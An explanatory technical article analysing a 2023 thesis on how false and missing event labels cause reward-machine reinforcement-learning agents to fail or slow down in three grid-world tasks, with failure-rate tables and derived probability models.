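Even a very accurate detector will produce many false positives relative to true ones if the event is rare. Parac and colleagues give the example of a robot in an office of 108 squares, two of which have coffee machines. Its coffee sensor has a sensitivity and a specificity of 99%. If the robot visited every square once, it could expect about two correct detections and one false alarm, so a report of coffee has only a 65% chance of being right. A report of no coffee has about a 0.02% chance of being wrong. An agent that knows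 these rates can use them to decide how far to trust each report, but Nodari's agents treat every label as correct.

Parac and colleagues also assume that the probability of each event depends only on the report from its own sensor. Swaps break that assumption, because a false event appears only when a true one has disappeared. An agent that modeled this dependence could treat a suspicious event as evidence that a true one was missing.

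### Other meanings of "hallucination"

"Hallucination" usually means a false statement that a language model invents. Nodari uses the word for an error in an agent's input rather than in a model's output, and the agent may respond to that input exactly as it was trained to. He chose the name following security researchers' habit of giving new attacks picturesque names.

Vision-language-action models turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. *Action Hallucination in Generative Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) also applies the term "hallucination" to movements that are physically impossible or break the constraints of the environment, such as passing through a solid obstacle, and to whole plans that break such constraints or fail to reach the goal. As with language models, these are errors in the model's output.

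The "state hallucination" in *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) looks more like what happens to Nodari's agents. The robot acts as if it had reached a state that it hasn't. For example, its gripper may close on empty air, travel to the destination and open there as if releasing an object. An agent that goes looking for a cookie after a false report of a button press behaves in much the same way. But a state hallucination doesn't require a false sensor report, because the robot can make this mistake even when its camera clearly shows an empty gripper.

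The two senses can also overlap in a single system. If the detector is a language model that can interpret images, and it reports an event that did not happen, that event is both a hallucination in the model's output and a false event in the label the agent receives.

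## What random noise did to agents in three grid-world tasks

Nodari tested both kinds of random noise on trained agents in three small grid worlds: Cookie World, Keys World and Symbol World. Hallucination noise caused more failures than blinding noise in all three, at every noise level he tried. But when the agents succeeded, the two kinds of noise slowed them by almost the same amount.

### One map, three tasks

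Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues (2019) designed the tasks for *Learning Reward Machines for Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*, where they proposed reward machines as a form of memory. Their agents always received correct labels, and the researchers listed noisy detectors among the problems they could not yet handle.

All three tasks use the same map, in which a hallway (room 1) connects room 0 in the north, room 2 in the south and room 3. The agent can move in four directions and sees only the contents of the room it is in. In Nodari's version, each move has a 10% chance of a random outcome, compared with 5% in the original. This makes it harder to succeed by memorising a fixed path.

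In every task the agent passes through the hallway several times, and Toro Icarte and colleagues point out that it needs its memory to choose the right direction there.

Nodari first considered POPGym, a collection of memory tests for reinforcement learning. Its tasks require agents to remember things that are awkward to express as a list of true and false events, so he used the 2019 tasks instead. He warns that these are probably too simple to represent real applications.

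Cookie World is Nodari's version of the cookie domain. The agent starts in the hallway, and pressing the button in room 3 makes a cookie appear at random in room 0 or room 2. Pressing it again removes that cookie and puts a new one in a random room, so an extra press can delay the agent but never makes the task impossible. In the original, an episode lasted 5,000 steps and the agent collected as many cookies as it could. Nodari ends the episode at the first cookie, with a reward of 1, and the agent fails only if it runs out of time before then.

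Its machine has the same four states as the perfect machine for the cookie domain: no cookie yet ($u_0$), a cookie in an unknown room ($u_1$), a cookie in room 0 ($u_2$) and a cookie in room 2 ($u_3$). Nodari adds a final state, $u_4$, for when the agent has eaten the cookie.

In Keys World, the agent has to reach a goal in room 3, but two closed doors block the way. Each door needs a key. The two keys are interchangeable, and each starts at random in room 0 or room 2, so both may be in the same room. The agent can carry only one key at a time and therefore has to make two trips. It receives a reward of 1 at the goal, and again it can fail only by running out of time. This task needs the most detailed record of progress:

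| Machine state | What it records |
|---|---|
| $u_0$ | The agent has not yet found out where the keys are |
| $u_1$ | There is one key in each room |
| $u_2$ | Both keys are in room 0 |
| $u_3$ | Both keys are in room 2 |
| $u_4$ | One key is left, in room 2 |
| $u_5$ | One key is left, in room 0 |
| $u_6$ | There are no keys left to collect |
| $u_7$ | The agent has reached the goal |

In Symbol World, rooms 0 and 2 each contain the same three symbols, a, b and c. The agent must first read an instruction in room 3 that specifies which symbol to collect and whether to take it from the north room, the south room or either. Collecting any symbol ends the episode, with a reward of 1 if it is the right one and −1 if it is not. An agent can therefore fail either by collecting a wrong symbol or by running out of time, which gives a reward of 0.

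The Symbol World machine has a starting state, a final state and nine states in between, one for each possible instruction. Nodari points out that this is an inefficient form of memory. The agent needs to remember only a symbol and a place, but a reward machine can't store the two separately, so it needs a state for every combination.

### How Nodari trained and tested the agents

Nodari gave his agents perfect reward machines, whereas the agents in the 2019 paper had to learn theirs. He trained ten agents per task with the deep-learning version of QRM. Training took 300,000 steps in Cookie World, 1,000,000 in Keys World and 200,000 in Symbol World, with correct labels throughout. (He also trained ten agents per task with reward shaping. The results below are for the others, which he calls regular agents.)

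He then held the policies fixed and ran each agent for 1,000 episodes at noise levels of 1%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%. An episode that reached 500 steps counted as a failure. He recorded the failure rate (the share of episodes in which the agent did not complete its task) and the time-to-success (the average number of steps in successful episodes).

When he ran the same test without noise, the agents succeeded every time, averaging 35.8 steps in Cookie World, 65.0 in Keys World and 18.6 in Symbol World. These averages are as low as the random moves allow, so he could attribute any failure in the later tests to the noise.

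To get this clean baseline in Keys World, however, he had to discard nine of his ten regular agents. When he first tested them, the ten together succeeded in only about 30% of episodes. Most had learned to walk into a wall at certain points in the hallway. During training, they eventually escaped these spots because one move in ten had a random outcome and the learning algorithm also chose one action in ten at random. In testing, the agents always took the action they rated highest, so they no longer had random choices to help them escape.

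One agent had learned an excellent policy anyway, which Nodari attributes to a lucky random seed. All the results for regular agents in Keys World come from this agent and 1,000 episodes per noise level. The results for the other two tasks come from ten agents and 10,000 episodes per noise level.

### How often the agents failed

The table gives the results at three of the seven noise levels, with the noise-free baseline for comparison.

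| Task | Noise level | Failure rate, hallucination | Failure rate, blinding | Steps to success, hallucination | Steps to success, blinding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cookie World | 0% | 0% | 0% | 35.8 | 35.8 |
| | 10% | 15.8% | 1.5% | 37.2 | 36.7 |
| | 30% | 38.7% | 6.0% | 41.3 | 39.1 |
| | 50% | 54.8% | 11.7% | 45.0 | 43.3 |
| Keys World (one agent) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 65.0 | 65.0 |
| | 10% | 18.5% | 10.3% | 70.4 | 70.3 |
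| | 30% | 48.4% | 31.7% | 87.1 | 84.7 |
| | 50% | 80.9% | 59.1% | 112.6 | 110.2 |
| Symbol World | 0% | 0% | 0% | 18.6 | 18.6 |
| | 10% | 0.7% | 0% | 19.1 | 19.0 |
| | 30% | 3.4% | 0% | 20.5 | 20.2 |
| | 50% | 7.1% | 0% | 22.3 | 22.3 |

The difference was largest in Cookie World, where hallucination noise at 10% caused more failures than blinding noise at 50%. In Keys World, blinding noise was also very harmful, but its level had to be about ten percentage points higher to cause as many failures as hallucination noise. For example, agents failed 31.8% of the time with hallucination noise at 20% and 31.7% of the time with blinding noise at 30%.

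In Cookie World, the relative difference in failure rates between the two kinds of noise was larger when noise was rarer. Agents failed 4.7 times as often with hallucination noise as with blinding noise at the 50% level, and almost 11 times as often at 10%. In Keys World, the ratio fell from 1.8 at 50% to 1.4 at 10%.

The ratio falls in Cookie World because the two failure rates grow differently. The first ten points of hallucination noise added 15.8 percentage points to the failure rate, and the last ten added 8.0. For blinding noise, the first ten points added 1.5 and the last ten added 3.2. A detector that is wrong half the time is fairly extreme, so the results at 10% may be a better guide to ordinary sensor errors.

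Most corrupted labels did no lasting harm. At a noise level of 1%, a typical Cookie World run contains about 0.36 corrupted labels. Hallucination noise at that level caused failure in 1.72% of episodes, so about one corrupted label in 21 was fatal. Blinding noise caused failure in 0.16%, or about one corrupted label in 220. (These are rough estimates that do not come from the thesis, and the second rests on only 16 failures.)

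Lost information is unlikely to explain the difference, since hallucination noise probably removed no more true events than blinding noise did.

The Keys World results come from a single agent, with 1,000 episodes per noise level. At 50% noise, the failure rates differ by 21.8 percentage points, with a standard error of about 2 points, so luck within the episodes can't explain the gap. At 1% noise, the counts were 14 failures and 8, a difference that could easily be chance.

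But running one agent many times doesn't show how another agent would behave. Two networks can learn equally fast routes and still act differently when the machine state is wrong, because neither was trained much on such situations. The exact failure rates for Keys World are therefore less reliable than those for the other two tasks. The finding that agents fail more often with hallucination noise is more reliable, because it also held for the ten Keys World agents trained with reward shaping, though by a smaller margin.

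In Symbol World, regular agents never failed with blinding noise in 70,000 episodes across seven noise levels. This doesn't rule out rare failures. By a standard statistical rule, zero failures in the 10,000 episodes at 50% noise is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.03%, and agents trained with reward shaping did fail once or twice in 10,000 episodes at several noise levels.

Both kinds of noise did the most harm in Keys World, where runs were longest (65.0 steps), and the least in Symbol World, where they were shortest (18.6 steps). A longer run contains more corrupted labels at the same noise level, which may explain some of the difference between tasks. Length can't explain all of it, because Keys World runs were less than twice as long as Cookie World runs but failed five times as often with 50% blinding noise.

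The number of times the machine has to change state follows the same order. A normal run needs four changes in Keys World, three in Cookie World and two in Symbol World. With only three tasks, the results can't separate the effect of length from the effect of the machine's structure. Nodari notes that the tasks do not differ much. All three use the same rooms and require the agent to fetch something from one of the same two rooms, so they are not fully independent tests.

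Because he treats the noise as an attack, Nodari also scores each result by how likely the victim would be to notice. With $F$ for the failure rate and $T$ for the share of labels changed, his impact score is

$$\text{impact} = \frac{0.5\,\sqrt{F}}{T + 0.5}$$

In Cookie World, hallucination noise scored highest at 30%. Beyond that level, the additional failures no longer made up for the greater risk of detection. This peak's position depends on the constant 0.5, which Nodari chose by assuming that an attack changing 20% of labels has a 50% chance of detection, an assumption he describes as arbitrary. For a faulty sensor, the failure rate is more useful than this score because there is no attacker trying to avoid detection.

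### How much the noise slowed successful runs

Unlike the failure rates, the average times of successful runs were similar under hallucination and blinding, differing by at most 3.8 steps across all three tasks and seven noise levels. At 50% noise, successful Cookie World runs took 45.0 steps with hallucination and 43.3 with blinding, compared with 35.8 without noise. Keys World runs took 112.6 and 110.2 steps, up from 65.0. In Symbol World, both averages were 22.3, up from 18.6.

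Both kinds of noise therefore slow the agents, but they differ in how often they make an agent fail. Nodari similarly suggests, based on the Keys World results, that frequent errors in the agent's picture of the world cause the slowdown, whether or not those errors involve false events.

Time-to-success leaves out every failed episode, however, and at high noise levels that is a large part of the data. At 50% noise, the Keys World average for hallucination covers only 19% of episodes, and the one for blinding covers 41%. Someone who has to wait for the agent cares about the other episodes too. Counting each failure in Cookie World and Keys World as the full 500 steps gives these average episode lengths at 50% noise (calculated from the thesis's figures):

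| Task | Hallucination | Blinding |
|---|---|---|
| Cookie World | 294 steps | 97 steps |
| Keys World | 426 steps | 341 steps |
| Symbol World | 22 steps | 22 steps |

By this measure, Cookie World episodes lasted three times as long on average with hallucination noise as with blinding noise. In Symbol World, the two still did not differ, because failed runs ended as quickly as successful ones.

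Averaging only the successful runs can also make the noise look less disruptive than it was. The longer a run lasts, the more chances the noise has to produce a fatal label, so the successful runs tend to be those that would have been short anyway. This bias is larger for hallucination noise, which removes more runs from the average. The two kinds of noise may therefore differ more in how much they slow the agent than the two columns of times suggest.

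The 500-step limit is 14 times the normal length of a Cookie World run but less than eight times that of a Keys World run. Some of the Keys World failures could therefore be slow runs that would have succeeded with more time.

The averages suggest that this was uncommon. Suppose the Keys World agent had the same chance of finishing at every step, and that chance was such that 41% of runs finished within the limit, as they did with blinding noise at 50%. The successful runs would then have taken about 228 steps on average. They actually took 110, so the successes came much earlier than slow, steady progress would predict. Most of the failed runs had probably got stuck. (This calculation is not in the thesis either, and it is only a rough check, because Nodari reports averages and not the times of individual runs.)

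The same lack of detail hides any differences between agents. A 54.8% failure rate over ten agents could mean that all ten failed about half the time, or that some failed much more often than others.

### Wrong symbols

In Cookie World and Keys World, every failed episode ends with the agent out of time and a reward of 0, so the failure rate can't show whether the agent was pursuing something that didn't exist, standing still, or moving back and forth. In Symbol World, the reward does distinguish between choosing a wrong symbol, which gives −1, and running out of time, which gives 0.

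The average reward of failed Symbol World episodes with hallucination noise was exactly −1 at every noise level, so every failure ended at a wrong symbol and none ran out of time. At 50% noise, about 713 of 10,000 episodes failed.

The agents also reached the wrong symbols about as quickly as the right ones. At 50% noise, failed runs took 22.6 steps on average and successful runs took 22.3. At 1% noise, the averages were 18.8 and 18.6. An agent confused about where to go would probably have wandered for longer before picking something up.

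Nodari concludes that false labels made these agents misunderstand their instructions, and that they then carried out the wrong ones without difficulty. The published results don't include machine states, so he infers this from the rewards and times. The inference is strong because it explains both. Random moves alone can't have caused the failures, since the same agents made random moves in the baseline test and never failed.

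The failure rate probably understates how often an agent had the wrong instruction in memory, because some mistakes are harmless. Suppose the instruction is to collect symbol a from either room, and a false label makes the machine record "a from the north room". The agent will go north, collect a and receive the full reward, so the episode looks the same in the results as one without an error.

The low failure rate in Symbol World is also a poor measure of how bad each failure was. A Cookie World agent that runs out of time has wasted 500 steps but gets no penalty, while a Symbol World agent that picks the wrong symbol can't undo its choice and is penalized for it. At 50% hallucination noise, the average reward per episode, calculated from the failure rates and the rewards for each outcome, was about 0.45 in Cookie World and 0.86 in Symbol World, where a failure earns two points less than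 a success. If the penalty for a wrong choice were 20 instead of 1, the Symbol World average would be −0.50, the lowest of the three tasks, even though Symbol World had the fewest failures.

### Repeats since 2023

No one appears to have published a repeat of the comparison since Nodari finished his thesis in 2023. The closest later work is a 2026 paper by Parac and colleagues, which Nodari co-wrote. It cites the thesis as evidence that wrong labels make agents skip necessary subtasks or pursue wrong objectives. *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (2024), an earlier paper from the same group, also cites the thesis.

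The 2026 experiments by Parac and colleagues can't confirm or refute the difference between false and missing events, because they never vary the two separately. Each noisy sensor's sensitivity and specificity are set to the same value, so a sensor that reports more false events also misses more real ones. The experiments also use other tasks, some set in an office grid and the rest in WaterWorld, where a floating agent has to touch coloured balls in a certain order.

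ISA, one of the methods tested, treats every label as correct, as Nodari's agents do. In five of the six main tasks, it did well with perfect sensors and much worse with noisy ones. In the sixth, it failed even with perfect sensors because learning the reward machine took too long. The drop under noise supports the general finding that trusting every label is risky. But ISA also has to learn its reward machine from the noisy labels, so its failures under noise could come from learning the wrong machine, tracking the wrong state in it, or both.

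In another test, Parac and colleagues replaced the simulated sensors with trained classifiers, which are closer to real detectors. The classifiers made both kinds of error, at different rates for different events. Even agents with a correct, hand-built machine then fell short of the best possible performance. Again, the results do not show which kind of error caused the shortfall.

Repeating Nodari's comparison would not take much computing by current standards. The repeat would be most informative if it included several well-trained regular agents in Keys World and a third kind of noise that adds false events without deleting true ones.

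## Why a false event can change the goal while a missing one usually costs time

In Nodari's 2023 experiments, false events made agents fail far more often than missing events did, yet both slowed the successful runs by about the same amount. An explanation has to cover both results. The most plausible one rests on five claims:

1. The agent acts on its machine state, whether or not that state is true.
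2. A false event can move the machine to another state.
3. A missing event normally leaves the machine where it is.
4. The detector reports many true events more than once, so a later report can make up for a lost one.
5. After a wrong transition, the machine often has no way back.

If all five hold, a missing event delays the agent, while a false one can give it a wrong objective for the rest of the episode. None of them holds everywhere, though, and the exceptions turn out to explain most of the failures under blinding noise in Cookie World. (The failure rates and times below come from the thesis. The calculations based on them do not.)

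### What memory exposes

Nodari's noise changed only the labels, so it could affect his agents' behaviour only through the machine state. Since the same agents never failed without noise, practically all their failures must have happened that way.

Neither kind of noise affects an agent with no machine or a one-state machine. The simplest of the three cookie machines that Toro Icarte and colleagues drew has only one state, so no label, true or false, can move it to another. But an agent with that machine can't do the task, which requires memory.

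Noise in the observations themselves would still reach an agent without memory, but each error would last one step. The agent would make one bad move, receive a correct observation and carry on. A short memory extends this a little. One of the standard agents in the 2021 paper received its last ten observations at once, which is enough in principle, since the best path between any two rooms takes fewer than ten steps. A false observation would drop out of such a window after ten steps. A machine state has no expiry date. That is useful for an agent that must remember something for a long time, and it is also why one bad label can ruin a run. (The agent with the ten-observation window made little progress on any of the three tasks, so forgetting is not much of a solution.)

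### Most false events match no rule

In these tasks, a false event rarely makes the machine change state, because a rule applies only if the label contains exactly the right events. Toro Icarte and colleagues define the rules so that any event a rule doesn't list must be absent from the label.

At the start of Cookie World, the machine is in $u_0$ and leaves it only when the label is {3, B}, which means the agent is in room 3 and has pressed the button. In the hallway, the true label is {1}. The noise that Nodari and Cerutti describe swaps one event for another or deletes it, so it can turn {1} into {B} or {3}, but never into {3, B}. So no single hallucination on the way to the button room can move the machine out of $u_0$.

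After the button press, the machine is in $u_1$, "a cookie in an unknown room", and a corrupted label in the same hallway can now do harm. This state has rules for {0} and {2} because the agent needs to record which room it has found empty. If all eight events are equally likely as replacements, a quarter of corrupted hallway labels are {0} or {2}. Either one makes the machine record a location for the cookie before the agent has looked anywhere.

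Other machines are less strict. Parac and colleagues write their rules as logical formulas that name only the events that matter. In their version of the coffee task, one rule moves the machine to a new state if the label contains coffee but not the office or a decoration, whatever else it contains. Adding a false coffee event to almost any label would satisfy that rule. Nodari's results might therefore understate the harm from false events in machines like these, although nobody has tested this.

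Exact matching also explains why a missing event usually triggers nothing. If noise removes B from {3, B}, the label {3} remains, and $u_0$ has no rule for it.

The slowdown is probably similar for both kinds of noise because a label with one event swapped is as useless to the machine as a label with one event deleted. Neither matches the rule that the true label would have matched, so at the same noise level, both kinds of noise spoil about the same number of useful labels.

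### What a lost report costs

Suppose the noise destroys each report of an event with probability $p$, independently of the others. The detector then has to report the event $1/(1-p)$ times on average before one report gets through, which means

$$\frac{1}{1-p} - 1 = \frac{p}{1-p}$$

lost reports per event. That is 0.11 at 10% noise and 1 at 50%. Losing ten reports in a row at 50% noise has a probability of about 0.1%, so as long as the reports keep coming, lost ones should cause delay and hardly any failures.

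If blinding slows agents by making them wait for another report, the extra steps should grow in proportion to $p/(1-p)$. The table's predictions for other noise levels are scaled from the delay at 50% noise.

| Noise level | Cookie World, predicted | Observed | Keys World, predicted | Observed | Symbol World, predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.9 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
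| 20% | 1.9 | 1.9 | 11.3 | 11.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 30% | 3.2 | 3.3 | 19.4 | 19.7 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 40% | 5.0 | 4.9 | 30.1 | 30.4 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 50% | (given) | 7.5 | (given) | 45.2 | (given) | 3.7 |

*Extra steps in successful runs under blinding noise, compared with runs without noise.*

The fit is very good, given that the Keys World column comes from one agent and leaves out most runs at 50% noise. It supports the claim that successful agents mostly lost time waiting for reports to appear again.

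How long it takes to get a repeat report depends on the event. The label for a room with a cookie in it appears again at every step the agent spends there. A button press produces only one report, so the agent has to step away and press again to get another. Some reports in Keys World stop altogether.

### No way back

A missed button press corrects itself, because the policy for $u_0$ keeps sending the agent back to the button.

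A false cookie location isn't corrected when the agent checks the room. Suppose the cookie is in room 0, but the machine is in $u_3$, the state that means "the cookie is in room 2". The agent goes to room 2 and finds nothing, so the true label is {2}. The machine has no rule for that label in $u_3$, because with correct labels an agent in $u_3$ could never find room 2 empty. The machine therefore stays in $u_3$, which it can leave only on the label for eating the cookie in room 2.

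The sources differ on whether pressing the button again makes the machine leave a location state. In the 2021 paper, Toro Icarte and colleagues write that it does, which would make sense because the press moves the cookie. Nodari describes the state for "a cookie in an unknown room" as having a single transition leading into it, from $u_0$, so in his version a second press would not reset anything. The difference is probably small in practice, because an agent in $u_3$ heads for room 2 and the button is in room 3.

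Adding a rule could change this. If the label {2} moved the machine from $u_3$ to $u_2$, "the cookie is in room 0", an agent that found room 2 empty would simply try the other room. A false location would then usually cost a detour and not the episode. So the permanence of the error is a property of this machine, and not of false events in general. (The extra rule would bring its own trouble: any label that lost the cookie while the agent was walking up to it would send the agent away again.)

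Even without such a rule, some false transitions do no harm. In the hallway, a false {0} and a false {2} are equally likely, so half of the false locations happen to be correct. In those cases, the agent goes straight to the cookie without searching.

### Late, stuck or in the wrong place

An error in the labels can end in three quite different ways.

The agent may only be late. It repeats or prolongs something it was already doing until a correct report arrives.

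After a false event, an agent may pursue a goal that it can't reach, such as a cookie in an empty room, until time runs out. This happens after a false button press in Simple Cookie World and after a false location in the full Cookie World. Nodari counts a run as a failure after 500 steps, but a higher limit wouldn't help an agent that is in the wrong room and has no rule for leaving it.

A false event may also lead the agent to a wrong goal. In Symbol World, reaching any symbol ends the episode, so an agent with a false instruction finishes on time but receives a penalty. Nodari and Cerutti point out that even if the noise stopped completely after changing the instruction, the agent would still be "doomed to fail the task".

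Whether a wrong objective leads to a timeout or to a wrong goal depends on the environment, not the noise. In Cookie World, the wrong room has nothing to collect, so the agent times out. If that room held a poisoned cookie, the same false label would lead the agent to a wrong goal. This distinction may matter more to an engineer than the failure rate, because a robot that has delivered the wrong medicine appears to have finished its job, which makes the failure harder to notice than a timeout.

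### How the risk of a false event adds up

If noise corrupts each label with probability $p$, and a corrupted label triggers a fatal transition with probability $q$, the chance of at least one fatal transition in $n$ exposed steps is

$$1 - (1 - pq)^n$$

As the agent takes more steps, a lost report has more chances to be repeated, but a false event also has more chances to occur.

When $pq$ is small, the formula implies that $-\ln(1 - \text{failure rate})/p$ is roughly $qn$, which should be the same at every noise level. For hallucination noise in Cookie World, it nearly is:

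| Noise level | 1% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 1.72% | 7.98% | 15.76% | 28.14% | 38.65% | 46.87% | 54.82% |
| $-\ln(1 - \text{failure rate})/p$ | 1.74 | 1.66 | 1.72 | 1.65 | 1.63 | 1.58 | 1.59 |

When the noise level rises by a factor of 50, the last row changes by less than 10%. As the previous results showed, the failure rate levels off at high noise, mainly because a run can fail only once.

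In the hallway after the button press, a corrupted label has a 1/8 chance of recording the wrong room (a 1/4 chance of any false room, and half of those are wrong). If every exposed step had that chance, it would take about 13 of them to produce a value of about 1.6. A trip between two rooms takes fewer than ten steps when every move succeeds, so the hallway accounts for most of the value but not all of it.

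The failure rate also suggests that errors in the hallway don't explain all the failures. A false room label there is as likely to name the right room as the wrong one, and the first label determines the location state, because both location states ignore later room labels. Hallway errors alone could therefore make at most half of the runs fail, but 54.8% failed at 50% noise.

A corrupted label can also mislead the agent in at least two other situations in the published machine. The first is when the agent is in room 3 but hasn't reached the button. The true label is then presumably {3, b}, where b means that the button is in the same room. If this label is corrupted, it has a 1/16 chance of becoming {3, B}, and the agent leaves to look for a cookie that doesn't exist. The second is when the agent enters the room with the cookie. If that is room 2, a corrupted {2, c} has a 3/16 chance of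 becoming {2} or {0, c}, and both imply that the cookie is in room 0.

These openings make a total of about 1.6 plausible, but the calculation doesn't prove it. Testing it directly would require the machine states from the individual runs, which Nodari didn't publish. The constant risk is better supported, because it follows from the failure rates without assuming where in the room the agent was.

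Keys World doesn't fit the simple formula. With hallucination noise, the same quantity rises from about 1.8 at 5% noise to 3.3 at 50%. But runs also get much longer as the noise increases, which adds exposed steps. Dividing by the average length of the successful runs as well gives a value between 0.024 and 0.029 at all six noise levels from 5% upwards, so each corrupted label carried a risk of two to three percent. This is one agent, and the successful runs may not be typical of the rest, so the agreement could be partly luck.

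### One dangerous moment in Symbol World

Symbol World agents failed in only 7.1% of episodes when hallucination noise corrupted half of their labels, because they were exposed to the noise so briefly.

The machine stays in its starting state until it receives a complete instruction, such as {3, a, n}, which means that the agent is in room 3 and has read "symbol a, north room". In the hallway on the way there, the label has only one event, so swapping one event can't produce an instruction, which needs three. Once the machine has recorded an instruction, other instructions have no effect for the rest of the episode. The agent is therefore vulnerable only from when it enters room 3 until the machine records an instruction, which takes a single step without noise.

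Even at that step, most corruptions miss. The noise picks one of three events and replaces it with one of the 13 in the task, which makes 39 equally likely results. For {3, a, n}, only four are valid instructions:

| Corrupted label | What the agent then does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| {3, b, n} or {3, c, n} | Collects another symbol | Failure |
| {3, a, s} | Collects a in the south room | Failure |
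| {3, a, x} | Collects a in either room | Failure if it chooses the south room |

A change of room is harmless if the original instruction was "either room". Assuming that an agent with a free choice picks the wrong room half the time, an average of 3 of the 39 results (1 in 13) lead to failure across the nine possible instructions.

All other corrupted labels match no rule, so the agent gets another reading. At each reading, the machine accepts the true instruction with probability $1 - p$, accepts a false one with probability $4p/39$, and otherwise waits. The chance of failing is therefore

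$$\frac{p/13}{1 - p + 4p/39}$$

| Noise level | Predicted failure rate | Regular agents | Agents with reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.08% | 0.09% | 0.08% |
| 5% | 0.40% | 0.56% | 0.41% |
| 10% | 0.85% | 0.70% | 0.94% |
| 20% | 1.88% | 2.03% | 1.86% |
| 30% | 3.16% | 3.42% | 2.67% |
| 40% | 4.80% | 4.65% | 4.35% |
| 50% | 6.98% | 7.13% | 7.18% |

This formula uses only the number of events, the rules of the machine and the noise procedure, not the results, and its predictions are close to the observed rates for both groups of agents. The agreement between the two groups is also what one would expect if these failures come from the machine, which was the same for both, rather than from the details of each policy.

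Nodari and Cerutti give three reasons for the low failure rate: a label must be precisely timed to do harm, the task has more possible events, and its structure is more deterministic. The calculation supports the first two reasons and doesn't test the third. With more possible events, a random replacement is less likely to be meaningful. Real detectors' mistakes aren't random, however. A detector that confuses symbols a and b would turn one valid instruction into another nearly every time it erred, and the large number of possible events would no longer protect the agent.

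### When a missing event asserts something false

At 50% noise, blinding made Cookie World agents fail in 11.7% of episodes and the Keys World agent fail in 59.1%. The argument so far doesn't explain these failures, because if a missing event only delayed the agents, they should have finished late rather than failed.

This happens because {2, c} becomes the misleading label {2} when it loses its c, and {2} moves the machine from $u_1$ to "the cookie is in room 0". According to Nodari's description, that rule is meant for an agent that finds room 2 empty. The rule works well with correct labels, because the cookie can be in only two places and ruling out one leaves the other. But it also means that the machine treats a missing c as evidence of where the cookie is.

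The strongest objection to a simple contrast between false and missing events is that the difference depends on how the machine uses the label.

It is possible to work out how often this should happen. Suppose the agent has pressed the button and enters the room with the cookie first. Its label has two events and so three strict subsets, which the noise picks with equal probability. At each step there are three possibilities:

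- With probability $1 - p$, the label arrives intact and the machine records the right room.
- With probability $p/3$, only the room remains, and the machine records the wrong one.
- With probability $2p/3$, the label is empty or contains only c. No rule applies, and the agent gets another label at the next step.

The chance that the machine ends up with the wrong room is $(p/3)/(1 - 2p/3)$. The cookie appears in either room with equal probability, so the agent enters the right room first in half of the runs. In the other half, it finds an empty room, where the only possible corruption is an empty label, which does nothing. The predicted failure rate is thus

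$$\frac{1}{2} \cdot \frac{p/3}{1 - 2p/3}$$

| Noise level | Predicted failure rate | Regular agents | Agents with reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.17% | 0.16% | 0.17% |
| 5% | 0.86% | 0.80% | 0.85% |
| 10% | 1.79% | 1.46% | 1.63% |
| 20% | 3.85% | 3.32% | 3.52% |
| 30% | 6.25% | 6.04% | 6.10% |
| 40% | 9.09% | 8.54% | 9.14% |
| 50% | 12.50% | 11.71% | 11.87% |

Again the formula has no adjustable parameters, and it is accurate to within 0.8 percentage points everywhere. Essentially all the failures under blinding noise in Cookie World seem to occur because the agent treats the absence of an event as information.

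Most of its assumptions agree with the published material. The thesis gives the rules for {0} and {2}, its pseudocode draws a strict subset at random, and the machine it describes has no way back from a false location to the search. The weakest assumption is that an agent never recovers from a false location. The predictions are slightly too high at all seven noise levels for regular agents, which suggests that a few did recover. They may have done so by accident, because an agent that turns to leave is still in the room with the cookie, one move in ten has a random outcome, and stepping on the cookie ends the episode whatever the machine has recorded.

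When the agent enters the cookie's room, blinding is more dangerous than hallucination, because a corrupted label there misleads the machine one time in three under blinding and about one time in five under hallucination. Hallucination still caused many more failures overall because it can mislead the machine at any point in the crossing, while blinding can do so only at the door, and only in half of the runs. At low noise, the predicted failure rate is about $p/6$ under blinding and roughly $1.7p$ under hallucination, a factor of ten, which is close to the difference that Nodari measured.

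A simpler machine could make the agent safer against false events but more vulnerable to missing ones. Toro Icarte and colleagues draw a three-state machine for the same task, in which the agent always tries one particular room first and goes to the other if it finds no cookie. Only one false room label could then mislead the agent in the hallway, so the risk per corrupted label there would be 1/16 instead of 1/8. But this machine has no state for having seen the cookie. If it moves on whenever the label shows the first room without a cookie, blinding could send the agent to the other room at any step on its way to the cookie. If reaching the cookie took four steps, blinding at 50% noise would cause failure in about 26% of runs, twice as many as with the four-state machine.

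### Miscounted keys

In Keys World, the machine counts. An agent that enters room 0 may find two keys, one or none, and the machine works out from this where all the keys are:

| Label in room 0 | What the machine records |
|---|---|
| {0, k, k} | Both keys are here |
| {0, k} | One key is here and one in room 2 |
| {0} | Both keys are in room 2 |

Whenever the agent finds a key, deleting a key from the label produces another valid count. Suppose both keys are in room 0 and the noise removes one. The machine then records one key in each room. When the agent picks up a key, the label shows that it is carrying one and that another is still in the room. By Nodari's description, the machine's rule for this state requires the pickup to leave the room empty, so it has no rule for that label.

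The calculation used for Cookie World also gives the expected rate of false counts here. If the noise treats the two keys as separate items, 3 of the 7 strict subsets of {0, k, k} give a false count, compared with 1 of 3 for {0, k}. Averaged over the possible positions of the keys, the agent should start with a false count in 20% of runs at 50% noise and 2.9% at 10% noise. The observed failure rates are 59.1% and 10.3%, so even if every false count caused a failure, false counts would account for about a third of the failures.

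Some of the rest probably come from reports that stop. The machine can record that the agent has taken a key from room 0 only if it receives a label containing both room 0 and the carried key. The detector repeats this label only while the agent stays in the room. If the agent leaves before an intact label arrives, the hallway label shows that it is carrying a key but not where it got it, and the machine has no rule for that either. Once the agent has used the key on a door, the missing report can't come again, so later reports don't make up for the lost one. This explanation would also fit the order of the tasks, since Keys World has the most pick-ups to miss, but it remains a guess without records of the machine states.

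In Symbol World, by contrast, no part of an instruction is itself an instruction. {3, a} has no room and {3, n} has no symbol, so neither matches any rule. Blinding can therefore withhold an instruction but can't change it, which is why regular agents never failed.

These three machines suggest that one can predict the harm from a missing event by deleting events from each label that matters and checking whether what remains matches a rule. If it never does, as in Symbol World, random deletions should mostly just delay the agent. If it does, a missing event can have the same effect as a false one.

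### What the arithmetic leaves open

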